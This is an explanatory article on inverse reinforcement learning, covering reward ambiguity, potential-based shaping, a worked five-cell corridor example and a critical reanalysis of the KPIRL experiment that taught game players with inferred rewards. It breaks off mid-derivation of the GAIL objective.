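# Inferring reward functions that people can use: regularised inverse reinforcement learning for teaching

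## Rewards, policies and the inference from one to the other

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine learning methods that infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or move, and searches for the behaviour that collects the largest total. IRL instead starts with behaviour, usually an expert's, and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would be the best available. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They intended it for training an apprentice to act skilfully and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

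Economists have a parallel tradition, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Econometricians infer people's preferences to predict how they would respond to a measure nobody has tried yet, such as a lower Danish tax on new cars. Engineers infer rewards mostly to train machines with them. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Only the route planner uses those parameters, and it works equally well whether or not a person could understand them.

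A reward function is harder to use for a person than for a computer, because the person has to understand it and then plan how to act on it unaided. One experiment with a target-touching game set up roughly this situation, giving novices the expert's reward instead of the expert's moves. Many different rewards explain the same expert's behaviour, so whether IRL can return a usable one depends on the rule the algorithm uses to choose among them.

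### A corridor of five cells

Researchers in this field usually model a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action), a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

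In a simple example, a learner moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. The states are the cells, and the actions are a step left and a step right. Each step moves the learner one cell, except that a step left in cell 1 leaves it in cell 1. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "step right in every cell" or "toss a coin". Its score is the sum of the rewards it collects, each multiplied by γ once for every move that came before it. With γ = 0.9, a learner who walks straight from cell 1 earns the reward of 1 on entering cell 5 at the fourth move, so the total is 0.9³, or 0.729.

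The discount γ affects which actions are best. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through an almost identical corridor at three settings of γ. At γ = 0, only the last step before the goal has any value, so a learner further back has no reason to prefer either direction. At γ = 1, a wrong step doesn't reduce the return, because the learner can always turn round and collect the same reward of 1 later. At γ = 0.9, a later reward is worth less, so the shortest path is best.

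The value of a state is the discounted total that a learner can expect from there on. Under the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V\*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · expected V\*(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state. The value of a state is the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted next-state value that any single move can give. In the corridor, we can solve the equation backwards from the goal. Cell 4 is worth 1, since one step collects the reward. Cell 3 is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, cell 2 is worth 0.81 and cell 1 is worth 0.729.

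The bracket in that equation, before taking the maximum, is the action value Q\*(s, a): the total from making move a now and playing perfectly afterwards. Subtracting the value of the state gives the advantage:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Relative to the best policy, the best action in a state has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative advantage. (Murphy defines advantage relative to any policy, and it can be positive when that policy isn't the best one.) Moving left from cell 4 leads to cell 3, which is worth 0.9, or 0.81 after discounting, so the move's advantage is 0.81 − 1 = −0.19. Unlike the advantage, the immediate reward doesn't distinguish this mistake from the correct move from cell 3 to cell 4, because the learner receives 0 for both.

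### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

In IRL, the reward function of the Markov decision process is unknown, and the expert's policy is given instead. The corridor has eight moves, two in each of four cells, so the unknown reward is a list of eight numbers. The expert steps right in every cell. This policy is optimal only if stepping right has at least as high an action value as stepping left in each cell. These four inequalities constrain eight unknowns, and infinitely many lists satisfy them. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls the set of all such lists the feasible set.

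One member of the collection is eight zeros. If no move ever pays anything, every policy collects a total of 0, all policies tie for best, and the expert's is among them. So is the policy of walking into the left-hand wall forever. Ng and Russell's own condition for optimality makes this easy to see. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an explainer by Jordan Alexander from 2018, sets it out for rewards that depend on the state alone:

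(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every other action a

R lists the rewards of the states, P₁ holds the transition probabilities under the expert's action, and Pₐ holds those under some alternative. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state for someone who follows the expert from then on. The inequality therefore requires that the expert's action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those the alternative leads to. If R = 0, the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, so a zero reward always satisfies it. A quarter of a century later, introductions to the problem still mention the zero reward, as in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026).

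Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that the reward cannot be identified even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more data will not remove the difficulty. They trace this observation to a 1998 paper by Russell.

Martin's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a second degenerate answer, a reward that is the same constant in every state. This is true only of tasks that never end. If every move in the corridor gives a reward of 1, the expert's behaviour is a poor choice, because stepping from cell 4 into cell 5 gives 1 and ends the episode, while wandering forever gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If every move gives −1 instead, hurrying to the exit is the best policy again. A constant reward can therefore carry information when the learner controls how long the episode lasts.

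Other ambiguities are less trivial. Martin notes that R and 5R explain the same behaviour, since multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, class this as a harmless difference, which never changes the optimal policy, and distinguish it from differences that change the policy only in states the expert never visited. The second kind can occur in the corridor. Suppose all the demonstrations start in cell 3. Then a reward that also gives 0.08 for each bump into the wall in cell 1 fits them perfectly, because the best move in cells 2, 3 and 4 is still to the right. In cell 1, however, the best plan is to bump forever, for a total of 0.8, which is more than the 0.729 from walking to the exit. A novice who learned from this reward and started in cell 1 would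 learn to keep hitting the wall.

### The shaping theorem

Among the harmless differences, one kind matters a great deal for teaching. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described it in 1999, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Then add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

As *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) restates the theorem, the original and altered tasks have the same optimal policies whenever the bonus F has this form. For any other F, there is some environment and some original reward for which no optimal policy of the altered task is optimal in the original.

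Along any path, the first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The Φ(s₁) terms cancel, as do all the later pairs, and if the potential is 0 once the episode is over, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount depends only on where the learner starts, so it changes every policy's return equally and leaves the order of the policies unchanged.

Bonuses of other forms can lead a learner to the wrong behaviour. Murphy gives the case of a football-playing agent that earns points for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win the match. The same can happen in the corridor if a well-meant bonus of 0.25 is added for each step from cell 3 to cell 4, on top of the 1 at the exit. A learner in cell 4 who takes the exit gets 1, while one who shuttles between cells 4 and 3 forever gets about 1.18. If the bonus instead comes from a potential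 of 0.25 on cell 4 and 0 elsewhere, the learner gains 0.225 on entering cell 4 and loses 0.25 on leaving it, so each round trip makes a net loss.

Shaping is older than the 1999 theorem and comes from teaching. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed building up complex behaviour in animals by rewarding simple pieces of it. The notes also credit Porteus with a 1975 result similar to the theorem.

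### Two rewards for one behaviour

Φ can be anything, and one notable choice is the optimal value function. In the corridor, this gives potentials of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 1 to 4, and 0 for cell 5, where the episode ends.

Every move to the right has a new reward of 0. From cell 3 to cell 4, the original reward is 0 and the added amount is 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. From cell 4 to cell 5, the original reward is 1 and the added amount is 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which sum to 0. The left move from cell 4 to cell 3 has a new reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, which is the advantage of that move computed earlier. The rewards for the other left moves follow by the same arithmetic.

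| Cell | Optimal value | Goal reward, right | Goal reward, left | Advantage reward, right | Advantage reward, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.0729 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1539 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.19 |

The match with the advantage holds in general, not only in the corridor. Adding γV\*(s′) − V\*(s) to the reward gives, on average over the next states, R(s, a) + γ · expected V\*(s′) − V\*(s). The first two terms sum to Q\*(s, a), so the whole expression equals A\*(s, a).

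The two rewards in the table have the same optimal policy, by the shaping theorem, but the policy is easier to find from the advantage reward. A learner in cell 1 who is given the goal reward knows only that there is something good in cell 5, and has to plan four moves ahead to work out that right is the correct direction. With the advantage reward, the learner can pick the move with the higher number in each cell and does not need to plan.

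Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) prove this in general in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. If the highest reward available in every state is 0, no total reward can exceed 0, and a learner can always reach 0 by choosing a move with reward 0 each time. Every state therefore has value 0, so the immediate reward alone determines which move is best. The discount factor doesn't affect this choice, so even a learner with γ = 0, who ignores the future, acts optimally.

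They also measured how much using the advantage as the reward helps a learner that doesn't know this reward already identifies the best action. They ran Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, on 100 randomly generated grid worlds. It learned fastest with the exact advantage as its reward, more slowly with an approximate advantage estimated from 100,000 simulated preference judgements, and slowest with the original reward. These learners were programs, and unlike a person looking at a corridor, they started with no knowledge of the map.

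The advantage reward depends on its zeros being exactly zero, which is not visible in the table. If we add 0.2 to all eight numbers, the right move still beats the left by as much as before in each cell, so someone who simply picks the higher number still walks to the exit, but a learner who maximises the discounted total does not. In cell 4, stepping out now earns 0.2 and ends the episode, while shuttling between cells 4 and 3 forever earns 0.01, then 0.2, then 0.01 again and so on, for a discounted total of 1. Knox and colleagues found the same problem with estimated advantages. When errors let some loop of moves add up to more than zero, the best policy under the estimate never finishes. They compared planning with the estimate as a reward against simply taking the highest-scoring move. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the loop totals, together with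 whether the task ought to end, correctly predicted which would do better.

### Choosing among rewards with a penalty

The goal reward, the advantage reward and a reward of eight zeros are all consistent with the expert, so an IRL algorithm needs a further criterion to choose between them. A regulariser is a common choice.

A regulariser is an extra term in a fitting problem that makes some answers more expensive than others. The idea is familiar from drawing a curve through data. Infinitely many curves pass through ten points, most of them absurdly wiggly, and a charge for wiggliness picks out a smooth one. For rewards the general form is

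minimise  misfit(R) + λ · Ω(R)

where misfit measures how badly R explains the expert, Ω measures whatever one wants less of, and λ sets how much fit one will give up to get it. A constraint is the strict version, which excludes offending rewards altogether instead of charging for them. The mathematics is indifferent to what goes into Ω. It could count non-zero entries, or the length of a written description, or the number of steps a learner must look ahead.

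The penalty can't work alone, though, because a reward of zero everywhere explains the expert's behaviour and has the smallest penalty. Ng and Russell therefore combined two heuristics, as The Gradient describes. They maximised the difference in quality between the expert's action and the next best one, and capped the size of the rewards to stop that difference from growing without limit. They also penalised the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, with an adjustable coefficient, which tends to leave only a few states with any reward.

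On the corridor, two reasonable measures of simplicity favour different rewards. The goal reward has fewer non-zero entries (1 against 4), but the advantage reward has the smaller sum of absolute values (0.5878 against 1). The comparison is fair because shaping shifts both action values equally, so the difference in value between moving right and moving left is the same under both rewards in every cell. A request for "the simplest reward" therefore doesn't specify which of the two the designer wants, and they are very different for a person trying to find the exit.

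### Why infer a reward at all

Teaching someone to behave like the expert could mean giving them the expert's policy directly, without inferring a reward function. Ng and Russell favoured inferring the reward function because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient).

The corridor shows what it means for a reward to be transferable. Suppose a builder opens the left-hand wall, so that moving left from cell 1 now leads straight into cell 5. The goal reward still gives 1 for entering cell 5, so a learner in cell 1 who plans with it takes the shortcut. The old policy still sends the learner four cells to the right. Planning with the advantage reward gives the same long route, because that reward was shaped with the optimal value for the old corridor and still penalises the left move by 0.0729, even though that move is now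 the best one.

The succinctness of rewards is easier to see in a bigger task, because the policy "step right" is already about as short as a description can get. Rawat and Rust mention chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A policy for chess has to supply a move for every position that can arise. The difference is not always so large. Gleave and Toyer agree that a reward is often easier to specify than a policy, but they add that even fitting a peg into a hole from camera images has a non-trivial reward. The reward function behind the Google Maps routes has 360 million parameters, which is not short in any ordinary sense.

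Martin's slides go further and suggest that learning a policy from a reward should be easier than learning it from another policy. This is plausible for a program that can play itself millions of times, but a beginner at chess who has been told only how the game is scored still has nearly everything to work out.

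## The experiment that taught players with an expert's inferred reward

A beginner who knows only a game's scoring rules might do better with different rules inferred from how an expert plays. Mark Rucker tested this idea at the University of Virginia in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human Performance Enhancing Feedback* (2018). Rucker hoped that inferred rewards might eventually help with problems such as managing chronic illness or sharing a common resource, but tested them with a 15-second computer game. About 2,000 people played it, some 400 with each of four inferred rewards and another 400 with ordinary points. According to Rucker, the results suggested that inferred rewards can change behaviour predictably.

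Rucker then wrote the work up as a preprint with Layne Watson, Laura Barnes and Matthew Gerber. *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rucker, Watson and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest description of the game, the algorithm and two experiments. *Reward Shaping For Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rucker, Watson and colleagues, 2020) analyses nearly the same data again. It is the later text, although it carries the date of the preprint's first posting. In its title, "reward shaping" means any points that draw a learner towards good behaviour, not only those of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), as in the shaping theorem.

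Training a machine with IRL assumes that the expert acts optimally for some reward and that the learner can pursue that reward once the algorithm has recovered it. Rucker and colleagues note that researchers had stated only the first assumption. A person can pursue the reward only after somebody has found a way to communicate it. This ruled out adversarial imitation and similar methods, which adjust a reward and a policy together in small steps, because Rucker and colleagues could not imagine how a person would learn from a half-finished reward. They needed a standalone reward, which is a single complete reward function from which a new learner can learn the behaviour without the algorithm that produced the reward.

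### The game and its two experts

The player touches round targets by moving a cursor over them, without clicking. New targets appear at random places, five a second on average, and each lasts one second, so about five are on the screen at any time. About 75 appear in a game. A player can touch the same target again after moving off it. The filling in the centre of a target shows how many points it is worth, from 0 for an empty target to 2 for a full one. Rucker and colleagues chose filling over colour so that colour blindness and differences between screens wouldn't affect the results.

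Every participant played two games. In the first, all targets were worth one point. In the second, the control group again got one point per target, while each of the other four groups saw targets filled according to one of the inferred rewards. The researchers measured performance by the number of targets a player touched, regardless of points, but told players only to collect as many points as possible.

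Rucker and colleagues compare this to changing the scores on a dartboard so that people hit the outer ring more often. The obvious way is to give a point for the ring and nothing elsewhere. A more elaborate way is to watch people who are good at hitting the ring and infer from their throws where the points should go.

The two experts came from a group of 100 candidates, who each played the game twice with one point per target. The strong expert touched 64 targets in one game and 58 in the other, and the weak expert touched 20 and 21. An average participant touched about 33. Both experts were men aged 25 to 34 who used a mouse. They were also new to the game, so "expert" here means a beginner who scored near the top or bottom of the group.

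The researchers included the weak expert to rule out a placebo effect. Players can see that some targets are fuller than others, and this alone might make them try harder. The researchers considered adding a group with random points, but found random points so hard to follow that outperforming that group would prove little. They predicted that a reward learned from the strong expert would increase touches and one learned from the weak expert would decrease them. Novelty alone would change touches in the same direction for both groups.

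### Six features of a touch

Rucker and colleagues chose six features by intuition and let the reward depend on them. One indicates that the cursor is touching nothing. The other five apply only at the moment of a touch, and give the cursor's horizontal position, vertical position, speed, direction of movement and acceleration. The researchers grouped these values coarsely into three columns, three rows, eight speeds, eight directions and six accelerations, which gives 3 × 3 × 8 × 8 × 6 = 3,456 kinds of touch, each with its own reward.

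Such local features also make it harder for the algorithm to learn a value function instead of a reward. Suppose the features had included the distance to the nearest target. A good player is often close to a target, having approached it to touch it, so a reward for closeness would explain the play quite well. But that reward would measure how promising a position is, as a value function does. The drawback of local features is that a reward for touches alone leaves the planning to the player, whereas the advantage reward in the corridor spared the learner all planning because it had the optimal value function built into it.

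The choice of features also limits which preferences the points can represent. Rucker and colleagues illustrate their method with an expert who always goes for nearby targets. From this expert, IRL would learn to make nearby targets worth more. None of the six features records how far the cursor has to travel, so the reward can't represent this preference directly.

The inferred reward applies to states of the game, but players see points on individual targets, so the program had to convert state rewards into target rewards. Rucker and colleagues explain that it gave each target the reward of the state the game would be in if the cursor were on top of that target, with its movement unchanged. With the coarse grouping, all targets in the same ninth of the screen therefore have the same reward at any given moment. All nine rewards can change when the cursor speeds up or turns, and the player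 had 15 seconds to work this out.

### Kernel projection IRL

The researchers first tried an existing method that models the reward as a Gaussian process, a flexible kind of curve fitting, and returns a single reward. It never finished in acceptable time, because its computing time grows with the number of states and the game has about 10⁸⁹ of them. They then extended an older algorithm and called the result kernel projection IRL, or KPIRL. The game is named "huge" in the public code, mrucker's *KPIRL-KLA*.

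The older algorithm comes from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). It outputs a policy that performs almost as well as the expert under the expert's own unknown reward, though Abbeel and Ng say it may never recover that reward. The algorithm uses feature expectations, which are a policy's average discounted totals of chosen features. If the reward is a weighted sum of those features, two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same total reward on average, whatever the weights.

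KPIRL goes through these steps:

1. Start with a random reward and find the best policy for it. Call the feature expectations of this policy μ̄ and those of the expert μ_E.
2. Form a new reward, R(s) = ⟨φ(s), μ_E − μ̄⟩, where φ(s) lists the features of state s and the angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. States with features that the expert produces more often than the current policy get a high reward.
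3. Find the best policy for the new reward, and its feature expectations μᵢ.
4. Move μ̄ along the straight line towards μᵢ, to the point nearest μ_E. This is the "projection" in the name. The new μ̄ describes a mixture of all the policies found so far.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Return the reward whose best policy came closest to the expert's feature expectations.

Abbeel and Ng need only the mixture of policies, so they use the rewards only as a means of finding those policies. Step 6 is the change that produces a reward to show people. Rucker and colleagues say there is no guarantee that any reward on the list leads to expert-like behaviour.

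We can run the procedure on the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and a learner who starts in cell 1. The features count how often a policy enters each cell, with later entries discounted. The expert enters cells 2, 3, 4 and 5 once each, which gives counts of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Suppose the random starting reward favours bumping into the left-hand wall. The optimal policy for that reward enters cell 1 at every move, for a discounted count of 10. The first reward is the difference between the two sets of counts.

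| Cell entered | First reward | Second reward | Second reward with negatives set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −2.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2.84 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −2.56 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

The first reward is positive for every cell the expert enters, but the best policy under it is to shuttle between cells 2 and 3 forever. This earns about 9.5, while walking to the exit earns about 3. The projection step then mixes the two policies, 27 per cent bumping and 73 per cent shuttling, and subtracting the mixture's counts gives the second reward. The best policy under the second reward is to walk straight to the exit, which matches the expert exactly, so KPIRL returns this reward.

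This would be a strange reward to give to a person, because it penalises entering cells 2 and 3, which anyone starting in cell 1 has to cross, and rewards cell 4 more than the exit. The numbers make sense only as a record of how the expert differs from a learner who bumps and shuttles. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the reward in each round of Abbeel and Ng's method as a classifier, a rule that separates the expert from every policy found so far. A different starting policy can produce different numbers for the same expert.

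The kernel is the other addition. A weighted sum of the six features can make fast touches worth more than slow ones, but it can't make fast touches good on the left of the screen and bad on the right. A kernel k(s, s′) measures how similar two states are, and with it the reward becomes

R(s) = sum over s′ of k(s, s′) · [ F_E(s′) − F̄(s′) ]

where F_E(s′) and F̄(s′) are how often the expert and the current mixture visit state s′. A touch gets a high reward if it resembles touches that the expert makes more often than the mixture does. Rucker and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off smoothly with distance, and set its width by trial and error. They also made the directions of movement wrap round in a circle, and made the state of touching nothing equally unlike every kind of touch.

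On randomly generated grid worlds, Rucker and colleagues found that policies learned from KPIRL's rewards typically lost about 5 per cent more value than those from the Gaussian-process method, but less than those from Abbeel and Ng's original method. These tests measured the policy that a computer derives from the reward. The researchers thought the kernel helped people because, in their own play-testing, rewards inferred without it did not seem reasonable.

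### Four rewards from two experts

Because KPIRL starts from a random reward, it returns a different answer each time it runs. The researchers kept two rewards from each expert to see how much the answer mattered. In their labels, the first letter stands for the expert, high or low performing, and the second for whether a computer that pursues the reward touches many targets or few. Rucker and colleagues report how each reward's best policy plays:

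| Reward | Touches per game, expert | Touches per game, best policy for the reward | Distance between their feature expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_HH | 61 | 167 | 0.154 |
| R_HL | 61 | 10 | 0.071 |
| R_LH | 21 | 162 | 0.183 |
| R_LL | 21 | 7 | 0.017 |

Neither reward inferred from the strong expert reproduces that expert's play. A perfect follower of R_HH touches nearly three times as many targets as the strong expert and moves the cursor more than five times as fast. A perfect follower of R_HL touches half as many targets as the weak expert. R_HL is the better fit by KPIRL's own measure, which isn't surprising because R_HL's 10 target touches are closer to the strong expert's 61 than R_HH's 167 are. The 2021 version doesn't give these counts and describes the performance of R_HH's best policy as similar to the strong expert's.

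R_LH is even stranger, because it comes from a player who touched about 20 targets but its best policy touches 162, at almost the same speed and acceleration as the best policy for R_HH. Knowing which expert a reward came from therefore helps little in predicting what it encourages. A computer would follow R_LH and R_HH in nearly the same way although they come from opposite experts, and it would follow the two rewards from each expert in opposite ways.

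### Three repairs by hand

The researchers found KPIRL's raw output hard to interpret and assumed that players would too, so they altered it in three ways before showing it to them.

All states in which the cursor touches nothing have the same features and so the same reward. The researchers first subtracted that reward from every reward, so "no touch" was worth 0 and a positive number meant that a target was worth touching. This does not change how policies rank, because the game, unlike an episode in the corridor, has a fixed length, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount.

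The researchers then clipped the rewards at both ends. They raised negative rewards to 0 because people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and they wanted to keep loss aversion out of the game. They lowered rewards above the 97th percentile to that level so that a few extreme values would not dominate the display.

Clipping can change which behaviour is best. In the corridor, it turns the second reward into 0 for cells 1 to 3, 0.81 for cell 4 and 0.729 for the exit. A learner in cell 4 now gets 0.729 by leaving, but about 3.84 by repeatedly stepping back to cell 3 and returning. Leaving was the better choice before clipping only because the first three cells carried penalties. Clipping could have a similar effect in the target game. Players could no longer lose points by touching the wrong target, so they could sweep across empty targets on the way to full ones. This matters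 most for a reward meant to make people touch fewer targets, because touching a target can no longer lose them points.

The last repair was smoothing. A target's reward could jump whenever the cursor changed speed or direction, so the program moved the displayed value only part of the way at each update:

new display = old display + α · (current reward − old display), with α = 5/18

The display updated 30 times a second, so it took about a quarter of a second to cover 90 per cent of a sudden change, a noticeable delay when a target lasts one second. Because of the delay, the points on a target depended on how the cursor had been moving as well as on the present state, so they were no longer strictly a reward function of the state. The researchers chose 5/18 because it felt the most understandable when they played.

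KPIRL selected each reward by checking the reward's best policy against the expert, but it did this before the repairs, so it never tested the rewards that the players saw.

### Two experiments, two different winners

Rucker and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short jobs, and paid them 20 cents in the first experiment and 10 cents in the second, regardless of score. They kept only first-time players who used a mouse and whose browsers had recorded the game properly. This left 1,078 of 2,257 people in the first experiment and 2,021 of 3,898 in the second.

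In the first experiment, the researchers recruited players in seven batches at different times and gave everyone in a batch the same reward. In the second, they assigned each player to a group at random.

| Points shown in the second game | Experiment 1, mean touches | Experiment 1, p | Experiment 2, mean touches | Experiment 2, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per target (control) | 31.9 | | 33.1 | |
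| R_HH | 35.1 | .035 | 33.4 | .374 |
| R_HL | 33.6 | .088 | 33.7 | .365 |
| R_LH | 33.0 | .724 | 35.1 | .034 |
| R_LL | 30.0 | .162 | 33.0 | .279 |

Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large, in the predicted direction, if the reward had no effect. The p-values for the first experiment are corrected for testing two rewards per hypothesis, but those for the second are not corrected.

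In the first experiment, R_HH raised the mean by about three touches. This effect was small compared with the spread between players. A randomly chosen player from the R_HH group would outscore one from the control group about 56 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. In the second experiment, which used random assignment and had more than twice as many players in the R_HH group, the increase was only 0.3 touches. Only R_LH, the reward inferred from the weak expert, met the usual significance threshold of .05 in that experiment.

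Rucker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an expert's inferred reward can improve people's play. They attribute the weaker second result partly to random assignment, which removes differences between groups, and they found it promising that all four effects had the same sign in both experiments. R_HH, R_HL and R_LH were above the control group both times and R_LL was below it, but three of the four differences in the second experiment were smaller than 0.6 of a touch.

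### How far the data support a yes

The result for R_LH depends on a change of hypothesis. In the first experiment, the researchers predicted that both rewards from the weak expert would decrease touches. R_LH increased them slightly, and the researchers then noticed that its best policy touched targets about as often as one would expect from the strong expert's reward. For the second experiment, they predicted that R_LH would increase touches, and the p-value of .034 is for that prediction. Revising a hypothesis before collecting new data is legitimate, but the revised hypothesis is about one particular reward. The original claim was that a learner shown an expert's reward moves towards that expert's level, and R_LH moved players away from the expert it came from. The later analysis tests the original prediction, and its p-value for R_LH in the second experiment is .969.

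In the first experiment, the researchers corrected for testing each hypothesis with two rewards. In the second, they gave each of the four rewards its own hypothesis and made no correction, reasoning that each hypothesis had only one test. But running four tests still gave them four chances to find that at least one reward worked. Applying the first experiment's correction method to all four tests multiplies the smallest p-value by four, giving about .136.

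The scores from the first game raise a more serious doubt, because in both experiments the apparent effect was already present before players saw the reward. Everyone played that game with one point per target, so the groups should have scored about the same. Rucker and colleagues report that in the first experiment the R_HH group averaged 34.3 touches in that game and the control group 31.3. The R_HH group was 3.0 touches ahead before it had seen the reward and 3.1 ahead afterwards. In the second experiment, the R_LH group was 2.0 touches ahead before and 1.9 ahead afterwards.

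The researchers compared the groups' first-game scores, found no statistically significant difference (p = .068 and .219 in the later analysis), and took this to rule out prior differences as an explanation. But a non-significant result doesn't rule out a prior difference, and the first-game gap was three touches, the same size as the effect they were claiming. They chose not to analyse each player's improvement because such scores have known statistical problems. People who do unusually well in one short game tend to do less well in the next, so some of an early lead would fade anyway, and subtracting all of it may correct too much. Using the first score to predict the second would handle this better. Even so, the simple comparison of improvement leaves very little effect to attribute to the rewards.

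The later version pools the two experiments, giving more weight to the more precise one, and reports that R_HH adds 0.94 touches, with a standard error of 0.547 and p = .043. The estimate is right, but the standard error doesn't follow from those of the separate experiments, 1.542 and 0.981. The usual formula combines them to give about 0.83, which makes p about .13, so the pooled result for the best reward from the strong expert isn't significant either.

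All four treatments were IRL rewards, so nobody played with points that a designer had made up, such as extra points for targets near the cursor. If R_LH did help, a simpler scheme might have helped as much. Players also saw the inferred reward only in their last game, which was the one the researchers measured. There was no third game with ordinary points, so the experiment could show whether people play differently while they see the inferred reward, but not whether they had learned anything. Rucker and colleagues list lasting effects among the things still to test.

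### Why changed points could help at all

The control group had the advantage of being scored on exactly what the researchers measured, the number of touches, because each target was worth one point. No other scoring could produce more touches from a player who could find and carry out the best policy. Rucker and colleagues also trained a computer player on the ordinary points, and it spent the least time without touching a target of the seven policies they compare, including those of the two experts.

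If an inferred reward does increase people's touches, it must therefore do so by easing the limits of human players. They have to choose among five targets that will vanish within a second, and they lose control of the cursor if they move it too fast. In a simulation, a cursor that moved at random touched about 71 targets per game, more than the strong expert did. Hand speed is evidently a large part of what keeps people from a high score, and a scoring system can do little about that except encourage them to move faster. It might also help them choose between targets or keep them from drifting off. The experiments recorded the cursor 30 times a second, but the published comparisons use only the number of touches, so readers can't tell which of these limits a reward might have eased.

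Rucker and colleagues suggest that R_LH worked because it came from a slower player and so represented an easier policy that still achieves many touches. But they point out that the best policies for R_LH and R_HH have nearly the same speed and acceleration, and that both are far beyond what a human hand can do. The best play a person can manage under a given reward is presumably what matters, and KPIRL doesn't calculate it. Pseudo-rewards, points added to a task's own reward to make good actions easier to choose, are instead designed around the learner's limits.

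### The questions the experiment left open

Rucker and colleagues ended with two problems for algorithm designers. They wanted efficient methods that return a reward function directly. Much of the recent work they knew of instead produced a policy that matched the expert. KPIRL does produce rewards, but it produces a list of them, picks one without any guarantee and picks a different one on the next run.

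They also wanted to know which reward functions are suitable for people to learn from. They had made their own inferred reward usable by shifting, clipping and smoothing it after inference. They suggested it would be better to build such requirements into the inference itself as constraints, "perhaps through some kind of a regularization function", so that the algorithm would check the same reward that the learner sees. They did not propose a particular function, and wrote that their work did not make it obvious "what those constraints should look like".

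## Penalties on the policy and penalties on the reward

Rucker and colleagues suggested that a regularisation function could make an inferred reward suitable for people to learn from. They were asking for a reward regulariser, which is a penalty on the reward function, such as one that favours few non-zero values. Most of the large literature on "regularised IRL" uses policy regularisers instead, which are penalties on how the learner chooses its actions, such as one that favours randomness.

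### One objective with both penalties

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, put both penalties into a single objective. They work with a cost function c, which is a reward function with its sign reversed, and look for the c that maximises

−ψ(c) + min over π of { E_π[c] − H(π) } − E_πE[c]

The last term, E_πE[c], is the expert's average discounted cost. The expression in braces is the cost of a rival policy π minus a bonus H(π), and the minimum selects the rival for which this is lowest. The search therefore favours cost functions under which the expert does well and even the best rival does badly.

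The policy regulariser, H(π), is the causal entropy of the policy, meaning the discounted total of −log π(a|s) over the moves the policy makes. The value of −log π(a|s) is zero if the policy always makes the same move in a given state, and log 2, or about 0.69, if it chooses between two moves with equal probability. The reward regulariser, ψ(c), can be almost any convex function of the cost, which roughly means any bowl-shaped function.

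People's recorded choices vary, but an ordinary Markov decision process usually has a single best move in each state. Adding a bonus for randomness, or entropy, to the expert's reward accounts for this variation. Rawat and Rust explain that econometricians instead assume the person sees something the observer doesn't, so a perfectly consistent person looks random from outside. Under the econometricians' usual assumption about the unseen part, this gives the same formula for the choice probabilities as the entropy bonus does.

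### How the reward drops out

To see what ψ does, Ho and Ermon describe each policy by its occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a), the discounted number of times it makes move a in state s. In the corridor, the expert who starts in cell 1 and walks right has counts of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for the four right moves and 0 for every left move. A policy's average cost is the sum of its counts, each multiplied by the cost of that move in that state.

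If we swap the order of the maximum and the minimum, which convexity allows, the cost function appears in only two places:

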